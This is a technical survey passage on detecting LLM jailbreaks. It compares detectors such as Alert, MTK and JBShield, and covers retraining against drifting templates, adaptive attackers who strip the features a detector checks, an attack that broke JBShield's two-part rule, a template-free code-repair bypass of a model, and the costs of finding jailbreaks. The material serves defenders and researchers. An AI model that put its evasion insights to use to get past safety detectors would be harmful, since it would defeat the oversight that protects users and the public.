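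The result suggests that different attacks work through different mechanisms inside a model, and that a probe can't rely on one internal sign of jailbreaking. Kirch and colleagues note that a shared sign could still exist in a form their probes couldn't detect. These probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, so the result doesn't directly measure how well a detector recognises a jailbreak's structure.

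### Training without any templates

A detector can avoid depending on known templates if its training data contain none. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on only ordinary prompts and plainly worded harmful requests, then tested it on harmful requests inside jailbreaks. The idea is that a harmful request leaves a trace in the model's activations even when a template surrounds it.

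Alert looks for this trace in the model's fourth layer, where the difference between harmful and ordinary prompts was particularly large. Part of each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token and multiplies them entry by entry:

output = context × gate

If a harmful request produces a large number in one list but a number near zero in the other, the multiplication hides it. Alert therefore reads both lists before the model multiplies them. It also reduces the influence of tokens that look unusual. For each list, it computes one average over the ordinary training prompts and another over the harmful ones. A token's weight under each average is proportional to

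exp(−distance from the average)

and Alert uses the mean of the two weights. Strange text from a template is far from both averages, so it counts for little. One classifier then assesses the context numbers, another assesses the gate numbers, and Alert averages their scores.

The researchers tested three attacks, including AutoDAN, with requests from three datasets. The table shows average accuracy on test sets that were about half jailbreaks, so a detector that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

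| Model | Alert | Best of five other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Vicuna | 90.0% | 79.5% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 55.6% |

JBShield, which needs example jailbreaks to learn its pattern, averaged between 49% and 51% because it flagged almost nothing. Another detector, which uses a language model to judge the text, scored about 52% because it flagged nearly everything.

Alert produces a substantial number of false positives despite its accuracy. Based on the published scores, on Llama 3 it wrongly flagged about 1% to 2% of ordinary prompts in one dataset, 8% in another and 11% in the third. These are rough estimates because each test set contained only about 40 to 100 ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a false positive rate of 8% would mean that only about 1% of flags were correct.

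Alert tries to ignore the template and find the harmful request, which is almost the reverse of structural detection. This makes it less sensitive to changes in templates, but it would probably miss a new template around a harmless question. An operator who wants to find new templates before anyone uses them for harm would need another method.

### Updating for one attack can weaken detection of others

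Adding examples of a new template to a detector is the obvious way to update it, but can have side effects. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama 3, MTK caught only 0.2% of prompts from an attack called SAA, which puts the harmful request in a template and adds a machine-generated suffix. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA examples and reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate near 5%.

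MTK then caught every SAA prompt in the test, but its average detection rate for the other 11 attack types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and the average for the other attacks from 47% to 10%. Replacing the same reference prompts with ordinary harmful requests had a much smaller effect on the other attacks. A developer who updates a detector for a new template therefore has to retest it on the old ones.

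Tehabsim and colleagues also show that a change in ordinary prompts can raise a detector's false-positive rate. They set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions. On real prompts from ToxicChat, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on Llama 2 this cut average detection from 97% to 57%. The two collections differ in source rather than date, but a gradual change in a service's traffic could raise the false-positive rate in the same way.

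The operator can cause a similar problem by updating the model whose activations or embeddings a detector uses. The update changes the numbers that represent each prompt, even if the prompt itself is the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a safety classifier's high-confidence answers were right only 36% of the time at the largest change tested. Its average confidence could still be 70% to 75%, so an operator who monitored only confidence might not notice the errors. The study recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update and testing them on newly labelled prompts.

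### Noticing that an attack is new

An operator could respond faster if a program detected when the attacks had changed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that examines a series of attack prompts together. For each known attack method, the program calculates p, roughly the share of known examples that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. It averages −log p over the last ten prompts and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting method. If even that method fits poorly three times in a row, the program raises an alarm.

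In tests that withheld each of 11 attack methods in turn, this program detected 46% of switches to an unknown method. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole series detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series, each from a single known method. Methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect, with a correlation of 0.98 between detection rate and distance from the nearest known method. A small revision of an old template would therefore probably not trigger an alarm, although an existing detector might still recognise it.

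The main limitation is that the series contained only attacks. In a real service, someone would first have to separate attacks from ordinary prompts, and a new template that the detector missed might never enter the series.

### From 2023 to 2026

The data of Piet and colleagues end in December 2023 and exclude attacks spread over several messages and attacks generated by a program or language model, so their results can't show how quickly jailbreak prompts change today. Self-training worked because the templates on a few websites changed slowly. Templates could stop changing so gradually if a language model wrote a new setting for every request.

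There is some evidence that users' behaviour changes less than their templates. Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed roughly constant over time. Their measures include length and variety of vocabulary, which can stay the same even when every phrase in a popular template changes. A detector based on such general features might therefore lose accuracy more slowly than one based on phrases, though it would start out less accurate. WildChat ends in May 2024, so this evidence is old too.

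The most recent evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updated a guard model for its customers between April and June 2026, when 15 new threats required an update. Some were new kinds of harmful content, and others were new forms of jailbreak, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese or disguised as mathematics.

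For each threat, staff confirmed the problem and collected at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts of the same kind, and a program checked them and kept those most useful for training. The company trained a new version on all the data kept so far. This took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The system handled 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

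Training the model on one new form of attack did little to help it detect others. Its F1 score on requests disguised as mathematics rose only from 58% to 69% after five updates for other threats. The sixth update, which included examples of that disguise, raised it to 97%. On role-play prompts, the original model caught 97% of the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless ones. An update with examples of both kinds cut the false-positive rate to about 2%.

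Ming and colleagues also tested *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system that updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. It never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked ordinary. On the other four threats, it marked only 20% to 60% of the prompts as unusual.

Sangfor's experience shows that a detector in 2026 can need several updates a month, but the data comes from one company's customers, and the study doesn't report how common each threat was. Sangfor requires a person to confirm every threat before retraining begins, partly to make it harder for an attacker to corrupt the training data.

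## Attackers who know which features are checked

Retraining can keep up with gradual drift, but an adaptive attacker changes prompts in response to the detector itself. If a detector flags the words "developer mode", for example, the attacker writes something else. The argument that this makes known markers useless has three premises:

1. Attackers can learn which markers a detector checks.
2. They can remove those markers at little cost.
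3. They get feedback, because they see which prompts the detector blocks and can keep trying until one passes.

Each premise is true of some attackers and some markers, but not all.

### Learning what the detector checks

Anyone can read the thresholds in NVIDIA's documentation or the shared NOVA rules, so an operator that uses them unchanged should assume that attackers know them. Attackers can also learn about secret features from a detector's verdicts. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek give efficient algorithms for querying a linear classifier, such as a weighted sum of markers, to learn enough to evade it. They demonstrate the algorithms on real spam data.

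Many attackers make no such effort. The seven best-known jailbreak texts in WildChat appeared almost 10,000 times, and someone who pastes a template from a forum doesn't need to know which features a detector checks. If one jailbreak in ten comes from a person who always evades the detector, and it catches 96% of the others, it still catches 86% of the total. But the jailbreaks it misses may be the most important ones, because people who work hard to evade a detector may also have more serious aims. One skilled person can also post a reworked template, which then works for everyone who copies it until the operator notices.

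Operators can limit the feedback attackers get by suspending accounts that send many flagged prompts. They can also look for repeated attempts in stored logs. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to research jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

Hiding the verdict is harder to justify to users. At launch, one restriction on Fable 5 weakened the model's answers without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology restrictions notify the user, which is fairer to people blocked by mistake but also lets an attacker know that the attempt failed. Hiding the verdict gives limited protection, since an attacker can often tell from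 the answer whether the prompt worked.

### What it costs to remove a feature

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter adds up the log-odds of a message's words and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer can change words, and each change has a cost. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes for which

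total fall in log-odds ≥ score − threshold

and makes them only if they cost less than the spammer gains by getting the message through. A spammer won't, for instance, change an advertisement so much that it stops selling the product.

An attacker who changes a jailbreak prompt to avoid detection mainly risks making it less persuasive. Suppose the invented detector with three features flags any prompt with a likelihood ratio above 1,000. A prompt with a points system, a compulsory speaker name and an order never to break character has a ratio of 8,000. Removing any one feature brings the ratio below 500, so the attacker will remove whichever contributes least to the attack. If the full prompt would succeed 60% of the time and a version without the points system 55%, evading the detector barely weakens the attack. If removing any of the features cut success to 20%, the attacker would need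 about three times as many attempts. The detector would then make the attack harder even though it flagged none of those attempts.

Real templates probably contain both kinds of feature. A ban on refusals may do a lot to persuade the model, while a placeholder or a note to the person copying the text does nothing. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, found that some techniques added almost nothing to an attack's success or even reduced it, so an attacker would lose little or nothing by leaving them out.

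Removing a feature can also get easier over time. When Jain and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the perplexity filter, the attacks could nearly always pass the ordinary version, but only 20% passed the windowed version, and trying harder to lower perplexity made the attacks ineffective. A year later, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reported an attack that passed a windowed filter and still worked on Llama 2, a model with strong safety training. The later filter was more lenient, letting through 99.9% of ordinary text, while the earlier one flagged about one in ten harmless requests. Still, a better search method may make it easy to avoid a feature that once seemed essential to an attack.

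### A filter that expects changes

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it considers which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds their probabilities:

probability of seeing message x as spam = sum of the original probabilities of all spam messages that the spammer would send as x

The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows the share of spam caught when the filter weighted a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed spam message.

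| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Not tested |
| Added words | 0% | 81% |
| Synonyms | 15% | 66% |

Neither filter wrongly blocked more than two legitimate messages. The ordinary filter failed completely against added words because harmless words lowered a message's score. A jailbreak detector has the same weakness if ordinary text can offset the markers it checks for.

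The improved filter's results assume that both sides know each other's costs and that the spammer plays the expected strategy. Dalvi and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. They also assume that the spammer doesn't know the filter has adapted.

When a spam filter and a spammer who added words to messages repeatedly took turns adapting to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that looked innocent in one round became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then abandoned them, and they began to look innocent again. This is a reason to keep old templates in a jailbreak detector's training data even after they disappear from traffic.

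### How many features an attacker has to remove

The rule that combines the features also affects the cost of evasion. If a detector checks n features and flags prompts with at least k of them, an attacker who starts with all n has to remove

n − k + 1

features. An all-of rule therefore fails when one feature is missing, but an any-of rule fails only when all of them are. The table applies this to the four rules from the earlier three-feature example.

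| Rule | Ordinary prompts flagged | Features to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Any one feature | 8.8% | 3 |
| At least two | 0.23% | 2 |
| Weighted, three points or more | 0.08% | 1, the points system |
| All three | 0.0015% | 1, any of them |

A rule that flags a prompt only when it has every feature raises the fewest false alarms, but it is also the easiest to avoid. It lets through any prompt that lacks one of the features, whether that is a harmless quiz or a jailbreak whose author has removed one.

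This trade-off applies when the rules use the same features. Better features can reduce the number of ordinary prompts flagged while also increasing the number of features an attacker must remove. Suppose a detector looked for three sentences from known templates, each found in one ordinary prompt in 100,000. If it flagged every prompt containing at least one of them, it would flag about 0.003% of ordinary prompts, and an attacker who used all three would have to change all three. But rewording a sentence is easy, so the number of features to remove matters less than how much each removal weakens the attack.

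Refusing only prompts with all three features, and using a looser rule for second checks, also makes evasion harder. An attacker who removes one feature avoids an automatic refusal, but the two remaining features still send the prompt to the second check. To avoid both, the attacker has to remove everything the detector looks for.

### How attackers broke JBShield's two-part rule

JBShield flags a prompt only if the model's activations show both a harmful pattern and a jailbreak pattern. Its developers tested it against an optimisation program adapted to avoid it and reported that no attack succeeded. *Revisiting JBShield*, published in May 2026, repeated this kind of test on Llama 3 with a stronger attack and identified three weaknesses: JBShield requires both patterns to be present, checks each at only one layer, and reduces each to a single direction in the activations.

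The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the prompt evaded JBShield's detector and drew a harmful answer. A version of the attack that ignored the detector succeeded with at most 6% of the prompts it produced. When the attack took JBShield into account, it succeeded with 41% to 53%, depending on the settings. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't solve the problem. Another component of JBShield, which adjusts the model's activations to encourage refusal, reduced the highest success rate from 53% to 31%.

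Every prompt that the final attack produced still showed the jailbreak pattern. The attack suppressed only the harmful pattern, which was enough because JBShield flags a prompt only when it finds both. Flagging either pattern would have caught all of these prompts, but also many harmless ones, since JBShield relies on the harm test to let role-play games through. The general policy of refusing only prompts that are both built like a jailbreak and harmful has the same weakness, so a prompt that triggers only one of the two tests should still go to a second check.

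The attacker in this test had far more information than users of a hosted chatbot normally have, including the model's weights and JBShield's thresholds. The attack also used machine-made suffixes, so the test doesn't show how easily a person could rewrite a forum template to avoid the detector.

### The rebuilt defence

The same researchers designed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It starts from the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The detector measures how closely the activations match this direction at three layers and at the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes how far these numbers are from the averages for harmless prompts, and does the same for plainly harmful prompts:

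distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for one group, and Σ describes how the numbers vary within that group. This formula, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in numbers that normally vary little. The detector flags the prompt if the smaller of the two distances is above a threshold.

The detector therefore flags prompts that resemble neither harmless requests nor openly harmful ones. It needs no example jailbreaks, only harmless and openly harmful prompts (100 of each in the main test). Like JBShield, it leaves openly harmful requests for the model itself to refuse.

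The table compares the two detectors. The first row covers 164 prompts from the attack that broke JBShield, and there are 50 prompts for each of the other attacks. The replacement uses a threshold with a target false-positive rate of 5%.

| Attack | Caught by JBShield | Caught by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The new attack on JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 91% | 96% |
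| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Five other attacks | 97% to 100% | 100% |

The replacement was worse at catching AutoDAN and PAIR, two attacks that produce fairly natural text. PAIR has a language model revise a prompt repeatedly, and the activations from the resulting prompts are close to those from harmless ones. The comparison favours JBShield on the standard attacks because JBShield had 30 examples of each attack and assumed that the defender knew which one to expect.

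The researchers then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded with 7% of prompts and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. It had to move the activations away from refusal to get a harmful answer, but also make them look like those of a harmless prompt to pass the detector, and these aims usually conflicted. Most attempts ran out of steps, while the successful ones tended to finish early, which suggests that allowing somewhat more steps wouldn't have helped much.

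This is good evidence that how hard a detector is to evade can matter more than how many features it checks. But the researchers tested only one model and designed the attacks on their own defence themselves, and other people might find better ones. With a stricter threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 81% of the attacks designed for JBShield.

### A bypass with no template

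Structural detection can't work against an attacker who doesn't need a template. The clearest recent example is a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

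In its first statement, Anthropic described the bypass as essentially a request to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later said the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The request needed no persona, placeholder or ban on refusals. Programmers ask for similar repairs every day, so any structural rule that caught this request would also flag a lot of ordinary work.

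People disagree about whether this was a serious jailbreak, or a jailbreak at all. Anthropic distinguishes three levels:

- A minor jailbreak gets past a classifier but reaches only behaviour that is probably harmless or, at worst, ambiguous.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

Anthropic put the Fable 5 bypass in the first group because the work was routine and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it gave specific comparisons. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

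Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon report, had already argued that any attempt to fix the problem would weaken the model for people defending software (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). A classifier can learn to recognise a particular plain request, but it has to classify it by what the user could do with the answer, and an attacker and a defender may need the same answer.

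### A proof that some prompt will get through

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no set of safeguards can stop every jailbreak. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev is a scientist, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The proof applies to a checker, a program that accepts a statement about forbidden prompts only when it can verify a proof of that statement.

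1. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. No program that short can output some of them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this fact about one of those prompts.
3. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Only the number n in this program changes with n, and writing it takes about log₂ n bits.
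4. For a large enough n, this program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the fact.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and extends the argument to models that accept prompts of limited length. The step from the theorem to this conclusion is weak, because the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden. A filter can also block a prompt without determining whether it is forbidden, and one that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak. The practical claim therefore has to be about filters that let ordinary prompts through. For those filters, Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. It is that language is so flexible and ambiguous that people can express a harmful request in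 far more ways than a finite list of rules can anticipate.

Even if the conclusion is right, an operator can't learn from it how hard it is to find a successful prompt, how common such prompts are or how much harm one would do. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding these prompts, and that new rules still make their work harder because prompts that passed the old policy may fail under the new one. In NIST's announcement, he says the goal is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and planning how to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

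### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI estimated that cost in its July 2026 tests. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add support such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

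The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance on each of four models. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas. The last column gives the estimated cost of finding a universal combination by random search.

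| Model | Universal, random | Universal, expert-guided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

With expert guidance, 77% of the 500 combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, but none were for the other two models. Safeguards can therefore greatly hinder attackers who use known techniques, though these results don't show how well they work against all possible prompts.

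The zeros are still compatible with Vassilev's conclusion. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, or 300,000 out of 100 million. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the results a floor and not a certificate of safety.

Timm and colleagues also excluded from their tests the attacks that matter most here, those that repeatedly change a prompt in response to the target model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes this as a deliberate choice to set a minimum standard.

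The results also don't show how well marker detection works, because they measure whole systems, including the model's safety training and any filters on prompts and answers, without isolating which part stopped an attack. The researchers adapted most public prompts instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the exact texts. If they were right, the wording of a known template quickly becomes less useful to attackers, though the technique behind it can still work on a poorly defended model.

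### Designing for an attacker who knows the detector

The easiest defense against adaptive attackers is to keep the features secret. Attackers must then use queries to learn what the detector checks, which gives the operator time to notice them. A detector can also choose at random which features to check, so a prompt that passes once may fail the next time. But random checks do little to stop someone who can retry without limit, so both measures work best when the operator suspends accounts after failed attempts. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in the detector.

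Choosing features that attackers need is a more durable solution. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model an attacker who has to balance avoiding the classifier against other aims. A developer could measure that balance by removing one feature at a time from known jailbreaks and recording how often they still succeed. Features whose removal makes the attack fail deserve the most weight, provided they are also rare in ordinary prompts. For example, an instruction never to refuse would get more weight than a character's name if removing the instruction made more jailbreaks fail.

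A developer also has to test the detector against people who know how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and JBShield shows how misleading a weak test can be. In a useful test, the attacker knows the rules and thresholds and has a fixed budget, and the developer reports both the success rate and how much of the budget the attacks used. A prompt should count as a success only if it passes the detector and gets a harmful answer, since a prompt that has lost its persuasive parts may pass without getting one.

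Tests that take little effort can show where to look first. In FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini, random combinations succeeded most often in the same areas as expert-guided ones, with a correlation of 0.93. Attacks that work on more robust models are also worth trying on less robust ones. An analysis published by NIST of a red-teaming competition found that such attacks were particularly likely to transfer in that direction, but not the reverse.

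Timm and colleagues recommend several independent safeguards that check the prompt, the model's reasoning, its activations and its answer. If any one safeguard can stop a request, an attacker has to get past all of them, but their false alarms also add up, as with an any-of rule.
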